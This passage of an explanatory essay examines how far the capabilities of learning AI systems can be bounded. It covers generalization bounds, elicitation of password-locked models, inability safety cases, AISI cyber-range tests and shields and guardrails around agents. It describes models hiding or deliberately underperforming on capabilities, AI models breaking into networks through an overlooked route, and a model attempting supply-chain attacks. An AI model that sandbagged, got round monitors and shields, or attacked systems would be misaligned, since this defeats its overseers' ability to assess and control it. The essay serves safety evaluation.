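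Amit and Meir used their bound mainly to train networks. They made related tasks from pictures of handwritten digits, for instance by shuffling which label belonged to which digit. After five such tasks, a network trained to minimise a version of their bound learned new ones with an average error of 0.75%, compared with 2.27% for a similar network that started from scratch. When they minimised Pentina and Lampert's looser bound instead, the error was 82.8%, because the penalties outweighed the data. A prior learned from only one or two tasks was worse than none. Amit and Meir measured these errors on test tasks and do not present them as guarantees.

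### Bounds for large models

A bound is vacuous if it is trivially true. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) gives the example of a bound that limits an error rate to a value above 100%. *From Low Intrinsic Dimensionality to Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds in Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Zakerinia, Ghobadi and Lampert, 2025) reports that earlier meta-learning bounds for deep networks are either impossible to compute or "vacuous by several orders of magnitude".

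Compression can tighten the guarantee, because a rule that takes few bits to describe cannot have memorised much of its training data. If a rule can be described in 1,000 bits and is trained on 10,000 examples, its error rate on new examples exceeds its training error rate by at most about 0.19, with 95% confidence. A network with 5.5 million weights of 32 bits each would need more than 60 million examples to bring that margin below 1. Zakerinia and colleagues trained such a network on 30 image-recognition tasks in a way that let them describe it with about 27 numbers per task. They could then guarantee an average error of at most 28%, compared with 66% when they treated each task separately.

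That guarantee covers new images from the same 30 tasks. A similar figure was obtained for a further task, but only after the network had trained on examples of it. Neither result puts a limit on the error for tasks with no data yet, which is the error the car parks' owners want to know about.

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) obtained guarantees for much larger models, with billions of weights. They fine-tuned language models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. They then trained a second copy of each model to imitate the fine-tuned one while changing very few numbers, in some cases only one. The copies kept 84–97% of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning, and the guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the measured accuracy. This is an advance,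 but the guarantee concerns a skill the finished model already has, on new prompts from the same distribution as its training prompts.

"Non-vacuous" can also be a low standard. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds how badly GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, predicts text. Lower scores are better, and random guessing would score 15.62 bits. With a calibration sample of 200,000, the bound was 14.84 bits, only slightly better than guessing. With a sample of 32,000, it was 20.11 bits, which is vacuous because it is worse than guessing.

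PAC-Bayes bounds can't yet certify that a large model will learn new tasks well, but a tester with fresh tasks doesn't need them. Zhu and colleagues point out that if the test data played no part in choosing the model, the compression penalty disappears and only a Hoeffding margin remains. That margin doesn't depend on the model's size. The difficulty is finding enough independent tasks, and finding new ones whenever test results have influenced the next version.

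### Where the guarantee stops

*Fast Rate Bounds for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning with Different Sample Sizes* (Zakerinia and Lampert, 2025) states the usual assumption that observed and future tasks are independent samples from one environment. A burglar breaks this assumption by choosing car parks deliberately. If the detector misses intruders in 1 in 10,000 random situations, a burglar who discovers such a situation can use it every time, and the detector will miss 100% of those break-ins. A learner can also break the assumption if it picks its own practice problems. It may pick those it already does well, and we would then learn little from its average score about its performance on the problems it avoided.

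Environments also change. If no set of tasks changes in probability by more than v, an average score on a scale from 0 to 1 can fall by at most v. A shift of 0.05 would lower a guarantee of 0.71 to 0.66, which may still be acceptable. Small shifts matter far more for claims about rare failures. A shift of 0.01 could raise a failure rate from 0.0001 to 0.0101, about a hundred times as high, so 30,000 successful trials may provide little assurance after a small change in the detector's inputs.

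Some theorists handle change by assuming a limit on it. *Statistical Guarantees for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning using PAC-Bayes Theory* (2024) assumes that the distribution over the learner's policies (its rules for choosing actions) never moves by more than r from one step to the next. Even if r is 0.01, the distribution could move by 0.5 over fifty steps. Anyone relying on this assumption would also have to justify the value of r, and past changes are weak evidence of how large the next one will be.

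Even in an unchanging environment, a system with a good average can do terribly on some tasks. Baxter uses Markov's inequality to show that the share of tasks with an error of at least γ is at most the average error divided by γ. An average error of 0.05 therefore allows an error of 0.5 or more in up to one car park in ten. The size of a possible loss also matters. After 200 trials with no losses, the loss rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.5%. If a loss could cost £1 million, the tester has not ruled out an expected cost of £15,000 per trial.

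The choice of average can make this worse. Zakerinia and Lampert distinguish averages that count every task equally from averages that give more weight to tasks with more data. Suppose the detector scores 0.9 over 160 nights in one large car park, and 0.5 over ten nights in each of four small ones. Its average is 0.82 per night but only 0.58 per car park. A company that reports the higher figure is giving a correct average per night, but it misleads most of its customers because the detector scores 0.5 in four of the five car parks.

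### Testing the assumption

One reply to all this is that testers can check their assumptions about the data instead of taking them on trust. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, pair a learning algorithm with a tester that examines labelled examples and accepts or rejects them. Many algorithms come with a guarantee only if their inputs follow a particular distribution D, such as a bell curve. The pair has to meet two conditions:

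- Composability: if the tester accepts data from some source with probability at least 1/4, the algorithm will, with high probability, find a rule whose error on that source is within ε of the best rule in its class.
- Completeness: if the inputs really follow D, the tester accepts with probability at least 3/4.

The user can make both kinds of mistake rare by repeating the test on new samples and taking the majority result. Suppose the detector's learning algorithm has a guarantee for brightness levels that follow a bell curve, but day and night footage produces two separate peaks. The tester may reject the footage, and the company then knows not to rely on the guarantee. The tester may also accept it, because composability allows data that differ from D as long as the algorithm still does well on them. This is better than relying on an untested assumption, because the user never has to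 know whether the data follow D exactly.

But the tester and the algorithm must both receive independent examples from the same source, and the guarantee covers only that source. The tester can establish that the footage up to June suits the algorithm, but not that July's will, because a burglar could wait until after the test to act. The guaranteed error is also relative to the best rule in the class, so if even that rule is poor, a detector may pass and still miss half the intruders. The tester may also reject data that suits the algorithm, since completeness guarantees acceptance only when the inputs follow D.

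Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's definition concerns the examples within one task. To check an assumption about the task environment in the same way, the company would need a sample of many tasks, because each car park counts as one observation. If a tenth of all car parks are underground, a random sample of five will include no underground ones 59% of the time.

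## Showing that a capability is bounded

Testing a detector on a random sample of car parks can show how well it does on average, but not what it is unable to do. Suppose the employees in an office building accepted cameras on condition that the detector would never identify them by their faces. The company then has to support a bound claim, which concerns the best result anyone could get from the detector. That result may be far better than the detector's average over ordinary nights.

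### One success against many failures

One success would refute the company's claim, but failures show only that these testers, with these methods, did not get the detector to identify anyone. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* describes the same asymmetry in the search for life on Enceladus, a moon of Saturn that sprays water from what is probably an ocean beneath its ice. Signs of life in the spray would prove that life exists there, but if a spacecraft found none, somebody would still have to explore the ocean.

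Repeating a failed method supports only a claim about that method, since a different one might work straight away. By the 3/n rule, 300 independent failures show with 95% confidence that the method works less than about 1% of the time. But a method that works 1% of the time has a 95% chance of working at least once in 300 attempts, so someone who makes many more attempts than the testers may well succeed.

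### A limit with a budget

"The detector cannot learn to identify faces" is too vague to test, because with enough money an engineer could rebuild it until it did. Whoever makes the claim has to state what resources it allows. Let b be a budget of data, computing, tools and time, and let E(b) be the set of all methods of training, equipping and prompting the learner within that budget. If S(e) is the average score the learner reaches with method e, its limit is

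C(b) = max S(e), over all e in E(b).

Testers who try methods e<sub>1</sub> to e<sub>k</sub> find out that

max {S(e<sub>1</sub>), …, S(e<sub>k</sub>)} ≤ C(b).

Unless its result is due to chance, every test gives a lower bound on a system's capability. To set an upper bound, testers also need a reason to think that no untried method would do much better. Occasionally that reason is conclusive, as when a detector learns only an 8-bit threshold and testers check all 256 of its states. For most learners the reasons are weaker.

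The limit never falls as the budget grows, because a larger budget allows every method that a smaller one did. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has measured how performance depends on one part of the budget, the number of tokens (pieces of text) that a model reads and writes. On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, AISI plotted the average number of steps each model completed against the number of tokens it used, up to 100 million.

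A budget also helps define what counts as a capability to learn. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as having a capability if it performs well with some reasonable prompt that does not supply the capability itself. Such a prompt may ask the model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but may not include a French–English dictionary. This distinction works better for skills a model has already learned than for the ability to learn. Labelled photographs of every employee supply answers as a dictionary does, but a detector that learns is supposed to learn from such material. A bound on its ability to learn must therefore allow this help, up to the amount in the budget.

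### Drawing out hidden performance

Elicitation means trying to get the best performance out of a system. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) describes a demanding version for language models. Testers try many prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, improve the harness and fine-tune the model on examples of the task. They continue until more work brings little improvement.

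The setup can make a huge difference, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. When improvement stops, the testers may just have run out of ideas. Goemans and colleagues recommend following public leaderboards to see which techniques work, but acknowledge that some people will keep their best techniques secret.

To measure how well elicitation works, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues trained each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password. For programming, a Deepseek model with 7 billion weights imitated a model with 1 billion. Other tasks included mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining mistakes in code.

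| What the testers had | How much hidden performance they recovered |
|---|---|
| A few good worked answers in programming or mathematics | Nearly all |
| A few hundred correct answers to multiple-choice questions | Most |
| Worked answers from a mediocre model | Often only part, however many they used |
| A way to mark answers, and a model whose visible answers were sometimes right | Most, in programming and in explaining mistakes |
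| A way to mark answers, and a model whose visible answers were nearly always wrong | Sometimes little or none |

The last two rows concern reinforcement learning, which can only strengthen good answers that the model happens to produce. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats a failure of reinforcement learning as weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability than a failure of fine-tuning on human demonstrations.

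Good worked answers from one subject often unlocked hidden capabilities in others, even when each subject had its own password. This is encouraging for testers who can demonstrate only some of the capabilities they are worried about. However, worked answers from a subject in which the researchers had never hidden anything did not unlock the others.

The mediocre answers are a more serious problem. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and Greenblatt and colleagues point out that their own results weaken the conclusions anyone can draw from such a test. If a model's hidden ability exceeds that of every available demonstrator, testers cannot avoid this problem.

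These experiments may also make elicitation look easier than it is. The researchers trained the models to be good at the tasks before hiding the ability, which may have made it easier to recover than a naturally hidden one. In a small experiment with models that had the password from the start of training, recovering the same performance took two to four times as much data. A model might also underperform on purpose, and nobody knows how closely password-locked models resemble one that does.

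All these models already had the ability, so the testers only had to bring it out. To find out whether a system can learn an ability it lacks, testers have to try to teach it. For example, a detector that has never seen a labelled face can't yet recognise faces, but it may be able to learn.

### Automated search

People can try only so many ways of teaching a detector. Adaptive stress testing, which engineers developed for software that keeps aircraft from colliding, lets a program do the searching. The program controls a simulated environment and learns from each run which changes bring the system closer to failure. It looks for the most probable route to a failure. If x<sub>t</sub> is what it chooses at step t, a run that ends in failure earns

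Σ<sub>t</sub> log p(x<sub>t</sub>),

where p(x<sub>t</sub>) is how likely that event is in real use. A run that ends without a failure also loses a large penalty, which is smaller if the system came close.

To test whether a detector misses intruders, the program could vary the light and the intruder's posture and speed. Suppose the detector misses someone in two situations: crawling in total darkness, which has a probability of 0.001, and walking slowly behind a trolley, which has a probability of 0.02. The program would rank the second case higher because it is more likely, and an engineer deciding what to fix should do the same.

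When the system learns, the program has to choose whole histories of inputs and feedback. It could pick which training images the detector receives and which alarms the guards mark as false, then give the detector a face test. If a score above 0.60 counts as a failure, the search tests the claim that the detector can't exceed that score.

Such a search may well find a history that no engineer would have thought of. If it finds none, the result is another lower estimate, and a rather weak one, because the program can try only a tiny share of the possible histories. The program also searches only for what its designers defined as a failure. It would miss a detector that had learned to lock doors unless the simulator contained doors and somebody had thought to check them.

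### Safety margins and trends

Clymer and colleagues recommend testing easier versions of a dangerous task as well as the task itself. The gap between what a system can do and what would be dangerous is its margin of safety. In the detector's case, a tester might try four tasks:

1. Match two photographs of a person taken on the same day.
2. Recognise that person a week later.
3. Name one of ten employees.
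4. Name any of 300 employees from corridor footage.

A detector that fails even the first task after serious elicitation is probably far from passing the fourth. This is much better evidence that its capability is bounded than failure at the fourth task alone, because an untried method would have to produce a far larger improvement for it to pass the fourth.

It does rely on the easy tasks being easier for the system as well as for people. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, gives some reason to doubt this. In one set of hacking tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones. The slight rise could be due to chance, but the scores do not fall as the challenges get harder. A tester who had seen only the Easy score would have underestimated the model on the Hard challenges. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra,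 scored 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group, Elite.

Testers can also project trends from earlier models. Clymer and colleagues suggest extrapolating from the amount of computing used in training, and Goemans and colleagues suggest watching for abrupt jumps within a family of models. But trends in pass-or-fail scores can be very misleading. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, a model completes each with probability p, and one failure ends the attempt. The chance of finishing is p<sup>32</sup>, which is 3% if p is 0.90, 52% if p is 0.98 and 94% if p is 0.998. A tester who recorded only complete attacks could see almost no successes for several generations of models and then nearly constant success.

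Counting partial progress gives earlier warning than counting only full completions. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps of The Last Ones, doing so in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16, so step counts could show that models were halfway through before any had finished.

### The inability case

Developers need some way to combine all this evidence into a conclusion. Many industries use a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. An inability case is a safety case which argues that the system could not cause the harm even without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues set out six premises:

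- A red team, whose members play the part of attackers, has identified the ways in which the system could cause unacceptable harm.
- The team has designed safe substitute tasks, called proxy tasks, such that a system which fails them could not carry out the harmful strategies.
- The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning.
- Fine-tuning reliably brings out the relevant capabilities.
- The system will go on failing while it learns, or while people modify it, during the period of use.
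- The red team is good enough at finding strategies, compared with real users and with the system itself.

Goemans and colleagues develop a template of this kind for hacking. One of its claims is that a model cannot enable a technical non-expert to attack critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The proxy tasks are puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to find hidden text. To set the pass mark, testers need to know how well non-experts and apprentices do on the same puzzles without the model.

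The template also lists what could defeat each step, such as a commercial incentive for testers to choose tasks on which the model does badly. Goemans and colleagues leave some premises as unsupported assumptions, and ask how anyone can know whether they have identified every relevant risk. They start with the easiest attacks, reasoning that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. Irregular's results are a reason for some caution about that inference too.

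The template from Goemans and colleagues requires developers to monitor for attacks unlike any seen before after release, revise the safety case when one appears and be able to take the model offline quickly. It does not try to list these attacks in advance. This is a sensible response to an uncontrolled solution space, but it no longer supports the claim that the model is unable to do harm. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm could spread faster than developers respond, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

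### Where the case breaks for a learner

For a system that keeps learning, the fifth premise matters most. Clymer and colleagues give the example of an AI system that, when released, is unable to help develop biological weapons, but then trains on hundreds of conversations with biology professors and infers steps it had not previously learned. They suggest continued monitoring, forecasts and a comfortable margin as remedies.

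A margin has to cover everything the system might learn before the next assessment. Suppose the detector scores 0.20 on the face test, the company considers 0.60 unacceptable, and a month's trial raises the score to 0.25. At a steady rate, the detector would reach 0.60 eight months after the trial began. But the rate may not be steady, because the detector could learn more from a single batch of labelled photographs than from a year of corridor footage.

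Forecasts based on training compute don't work for an agent that learns only through its notes, because its training compute stays the same as it learns. The tester would need to base the forecast on the agent's experience instead.

Proxy tasks can also go out of date. Testers use puzzles as a proxy for hacking ability because success at the puzzles has correlated with success at real attacks. A system that learns from real networks may get better at attacking them without getting better at the puzzles, and the test would not detect the improvement.

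Monitoring makes the fewest assumptions, but it detects a capability only after the system has acquired it. It also requires the developer to keep control of every copy. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, they can train the model further without telling anyone. Clymer and colleagues therefore attach each safety case to a deployment window, a stated period after which the developer must have the system reassessed.

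Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments as potentially strong but unlikely to scale, because a system capable of doing half of all paid intellectual work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities too. As capabilities grow, they expect developers to rely first on external controls and later on evidence that the system behaves well even when it could do harm. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also uses an inability argument in its sketch of an early safety case.

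### When developers cannot rule a capability out

AI companies have started to take precautions when they cannot show that a model's capability is bounded. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than its earlier models because it could no longer rule out that the model would substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

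OpenAI made a similar decision about hacking on 7 August 2026. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out its highest risk level, Critical, for Astra, a model still in development. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower.

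Without waiting for further tests, OpenAI restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights and paused internal work that did not meet the new rules. The precaution was justified in this case, since OpenAI later released GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level, according to Gooding in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

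When a mistake could be catastrophic, the burden of proof should fall on whoever claims that a capability is bounded, even though this will restrict some systems that turn out to be harmless. If the system can learn, the outcome also depends on how the claim is worded. No company could rule out that a general learner will ever acquire a given skill, so a rule with no budget or time limit would apply to every general learner and would not help anyone decide which ones need stronger safeguards.

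### From no successes to nothing else

AISI built a harder network, Zero Energy, to test whether models could break into a well-protected company when the designers had left no route open for them. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers three OpenAI models with their safeguards against hacking switched off, so the results show what the models can do but not what the public can get them to do. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs.

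The models received nothing but the goal of obtaining the encrypted form of an administrator's password from the company's research network. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports a median time and cost of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Some of AISI's caveats limit the presence claim. The network had no human defenders, lacked one of Windows' stronger protections and was simpler than most companies' systems. A misconfigured router let the models disguise their connections as internal ones, which gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended. The models may therefore do worse against a real company that is watching for them. The router is also a small example of an uncontrolled solution space, because AISI had tried to leave no way in and the models used one it had overlooked.

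AISI also noted that a better harness, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results, so even these scores are lower bounds on what the system can do. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so a tester who stopped every run at 50 million would have recorded at least half of these successes as failures.

AISI published the three results together, so nobody had relied on GPT-5.6 Sol's failures. But suppose a company had tested only that model in the summer and concluded that AI could not break into a network like this. In December, its finding would still be true of GPT-5.6 Sol and the methods the company had tried, but it would be almost useless for deciding how to protect the network. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI itself had expected its test to last "for a lot longer".

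These were three separate models, not one system that learned between tests. A system that learns, however, can become as capable as a successor model without anyone releasing a new version. Irregular's finding that no model solved an Elite challenge needs a date for the same reason.

### Why a bound needs a date

A limit stated in money goes out of date even faster, because the same money buys more each year. The research group Epoch AI measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that this cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. A score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents.

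*The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year. The difference compounds each year, so it matters to anyone who certifies a learner. Suppose testers want to show that nobody with £1,000 can teach the detector to identify faces.

| Yearly fall in cost | What £1,000 will buy in one year, at today's prices | In two years |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | £5,000 | £25,000 |
| 10-fold | £10,000 | £100,000 |
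| 13-fold | £13,000 | £169,000 |

The cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fastest just after a system first reaches it. Roodman and Bye estimate that it initially falls by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year, and that the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. A bound therefore stops holding soonest for a capability that is only just out of reach.

These rates are for answering benchmark questions, and the cost of teaching a detector may fall more slowly. They also reflect new, more efficient models, so if the detector's design stays fixed, the company can use the slower rate at which the price of computing falls. But if the budget allows tools, the detector may be able to send its footage to whichever rented model is cheapest that month, which makes the faster rates relevant again.

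The company could then claim that, until December 2027, nobody with £1,000 and a month of footage can teach the detector to name more than one employee in ten. At the 13-fold rate, its testers should spend at least £13,000 trying to do this now.

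## Restricting what the system can learn

After spending that £13,000, the company would still have only a dated estimate of what its detector might learn. Engineers can sometimes build a limit in instead. If no command from the detector can lock a door, nobody has to verify that it will never learn to lock one. Engineers can restrict four things:

| What they restrict | What they supply | What they can show | What it depends on |
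|---|---|---|---|
| The form of the solution | A trained system to imitate and a model of its surroundings | The finished solution has a stated property in every situation the model covers | The model is accurate and the solution stops changing |
| The actions | Safety rules and a model of the surroundings | The system never breaks the rules, whatever it learns | The model allows for everything that can really happen |
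| The results of learning | A measure of bad behaviour, an acceptable risk and data | The algorithm rarely returns a solution that behaves badly by that measure | The data resemble what the system will meet in use |
| The training data | A filter for unwanted material | How much retraining the restriction survived in tests | The filter catches the material and the system cannot get it elsewhere |

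### Solutions in a form that engineers can check

Neural networks are hard to verify but easier to train than simpler programs. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) therefore presents VIPER, a method that trains a network first and then, over several rounds, trains decision trees to imitate it. The network controls the system in the first round, and the latest tree does in later rounds. In each round, VIPER records the situations that arise and the action the network would take in each, adds these examples to a collection, and fits a new tree to a sample of that collection. At the end, it keeps the best tree from all the rounds.

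The sample favours situations in which a mistake would be expensive. VIPER gives situation s the weight

V(s) − min<sub>a</sub> Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the total reward the network can expect from s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the total if it takes action a first. In the video game Pong, a ball about to pass the paddle gets a high weight. This keeps the trees small. A tree that played Atari's Pong perfectly needed 769 nodes with VIPER and 7,967 with an older method that treated all mistakes alike.

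Bastani and colleagues also built a toy version of Pong, in which a ball bounces around a box and the player loses if the ball gets past the paddle at the bottom. A tree with 31 nodes played perfectly in tests. To prove that the tree never loses, they had to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the box always returns there within 40 steps. The ball's motion and the tree's decisions both follow simple linear formulas, so the program Z3 could search every possible start for an exception.

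Z3 found an exception. If the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Bastani and colleagues fixed the tree by adding a rule at the top, and Z3 then proved that no exceptions remained. Each check took less than five seconds. The original network did not lose from that starting position, but the researchers could not tell whether it would lose from another.

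The proof depends on an exact model of how the ball moves. They had no such model for the Atari game, so they could not prove that the 769-node tree never loses, despite its perfect record. They could only measure how far the recorded positions and speeds could change before the tree chose a different move.

This approach suits a system that learns because engineers only have to check the tree that training produced, rather than verifying what may be 10<sup>18</sup> possible trees beforehand. If the detector learned a new tree every night, they would need a new proof every night, which is feasible because each proof takes five seconds.

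Harder tasks need larger trees. For a simulated running robot, VIPER produced a tree with 9,757 nodes, which scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that people cannot follow the decisions of very deep trees, although a computer still can. None of these experiments tested anything close to a language model that writes open-ended text.

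### Shields

A system that learns by trial and error will try some bad actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a separate program, called a shield, placed between the learner and its surroundings. The shield either removes unsafe actions from the learner's options or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The learner opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save energy, without knowing how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The engineers supply a simple model in which water leaves at 0 to 1 litre a second, and enters at 1 to 2 litres a second while the valve is open. They also require that the tank never overflow or run dry, and that the valve keep each setting for at least three seconds, to limit wear.

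The shield has to act before the water reaches a limit. Opening the valve commits the system to three seconds of inflow, which could add 6 litres if no water leaves. To keep the level at 99 litres or below, the shield prevents the learner from opening the valve when the level is above 93. Closing the valve commits the system to three seconds without inflow, which could lower the level by 3 litres, so when the tank is nearly empty the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4.

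To find such limits automatically, Alshiekh and colleagues treat the problem as a game. An opponent picks any flow of water that the model allows, and the controller picks a valve setting. Let W be the set of game states from which the controller can avoid breaking a rule for ever, whatever the opponent does. In state g, after observation l, the shield allows the actions

{a : δ(g, l, a) is in W},

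where δ gives the next state. The tank's game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

They prove that a learner behind such a shield never breaks the rules, and that the shield blocks an action only if, under the model, that action could lead to an unavoidable violation. In their grid-world experiments, where a robot had to visit coloured squares without hitting walls or another moving agent, only the learners without shields incurred penalties. The shielded learners also tended to learn faster.

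Both proofs assume that the real tank behaves as the model allows. If a pipe bursts and water leaves at 2 litres a second, a tank that holds 4 litres when the valve closes will be empty two seconds later. Once the shield receives an observation that the model rules out, it allows every action, because such an observation counts as a win for the controller in the game.

Of the four restrictions, shields best suit a system that keeps learning, because their guarantee does not depend on what the system has learned. Suppose the owner connects the detector to the building's doors and adds a shield that blocks every lock command during a fire alarm. Those commands will fail whatever new tactics the detector learns. But if the detector learns that a certain kind of alert makes a guard lock the door by hand, the shield won't help unless the shield's model includes the guard.

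### Shields for language-model agents

Engineers may no longer have to write the model themselves. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that generates the model from a simulated environment and computes the shield once, before training. The demonstrations are still small grid worlds, in which an agent crosses slippery ground beside lava or avoids a pursuer. The software relies on a program that describes the environment completely, and a real setting such as an office building does not have one.

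Agents built on language models are even harder to shield. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that they typically lack both an explicit model of their environment and a safety rule to check against it. A shield can enforce limits that people can specify in advance, such as which files the agent may open or which irreversible commands it may issue, but it cannot ensure that the agent's reasoning is correct.

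Several recent systems therefore check an agent's tool calls, the structured commands through which it acts. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl and Maisel, 2026) translates written instructions into formal rules, which a separate program uses to permit or refuse each action. On a benchmark of medical tasks, these rules covered substantially more of the written policy than earlier hand-coded rules. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a similar shield built from a translated manual. The translation relies on strong language models and may be wrong, especially where the manual is ambiguous. The shield also checks only tool calls, so the agent can follow every rule and still tell a customer something false.

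These systems apply their formal rules consistently, which training a model to behave safely cannot guarantee. The remaining risks are that the rules may not capture what the manual meant and that there may be too few of them. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) observes that each such guardrail enforces one class of requirement, and that it is unclear whether the existing guardrails cover what real deployments need.

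*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) offers a much broader guarantee. It defines a programming language for agents that tracks the flow of information to prevent, for example, private data from influencing a message to a stranger. The proof covers every program anyone could write in this language, including agents that generate and run their own code, and has been checked by computer in Lean. Engineers therefore don't need to predict what code an agent will write, which is difficult when the solution space is uncontrolled. The guarantee doesn't cover what an observer could infer from whether a program finishes. It also concerns only where information goes, so an agent could still act foolishly on data it was allowed to use.

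For vehicles and robots, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends leaving the large model unverified and verifying what surrounds it. A monitor checks the learned controller, and a simpler, verified controller takes over if something goes wrong. This seems the right plan because direct verification scales so badly, but it is a research agenda, and its open problems include writing the specifications and making the simplified model of the world accurate enough.

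### Algorithms that may return nothing

A shield needs a model of the surroundings, which engineers often lack. If they have plenty of data, they can restrict the learning algorithm instead. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it satisfies

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

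D is the training data, a is the algorithm and a(D) is the solution it returns. The user chooses g and δ. The function g measures a solution's bad behaviour and is positive when there is too much of it, and δ is the acceptable risk of returning a solution for which g is positive.

The algorithm splits the data in two. It uses one part to pick a candidate that performs well and seems likely to pass the safety test. It then uses the other part to check, with a tool such as Hoeffding's inequality, whether g is at most zero with high confidence. If so, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it reports "no solution found".

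Suppose the company will accept a new detector rule only if it misses at most 5% of intruders, and sets δ at 0.05. Then g is the miss rate minus 0.05. If a candidate rule misses 2% of 500 test intruders, Hoeffding's margin is 5.5 percentage points. The true miss rate could be as high as 7.5%, so the algorithm returns nothing. With the same miss rate on 2,000 intruders, the margin is 2.7 points, and the candidate passes because the total is 4.7%.

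In one experiment, Thomas and colleagues predicted the university grades of 43,303 students in Brazil from nine entrance exams. On average, three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. For their own algorithm, they defined bad behaviour as a gap of more than 0.05 between the average errors for men and women. The algorithm's predictions stay within that limit with about 95% probability.

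In another experiment, the algorithm had to improve a simulated diabetes patient's rule for choosing insulin doses without making low blood sugar more common. A standard algorithm often returned rules that did make it more common, even though its objective penalized low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never returned such a rule in 200 trials, and it could find a safe improvement with one to five months of data.

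The user only has to recognise bad behaviour, not know which solutions cause it, so the approach suits a learner whose solutions nobody has listed. But the guarantee assumes that the data represent the conditions of use. Some versions, which Thomas and colleagues call quasi-Seldonian, also rely on statistical approximations that are reasonable but not strictly true. δ applies to each run, so if a detector retrains every night, the risk recurs with each retraining.

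### Leaving material out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to stop language models from learning about biological threats by removing the subject from their training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strong filter removed every document that contained two or more terms from a blocklist, which amounted to 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. A milder version, for the final phase, used a classifier to keep harmless documents that the blocklist would have removed.

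The researchers tested the models on related but fairly harmless biology. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions without multiple-choice options to compare, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, but the models still showed substantial resistance. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, had withstood less than a tenth as much retraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those safeguards, called circuit breaking, but had no effect on the filtered models.

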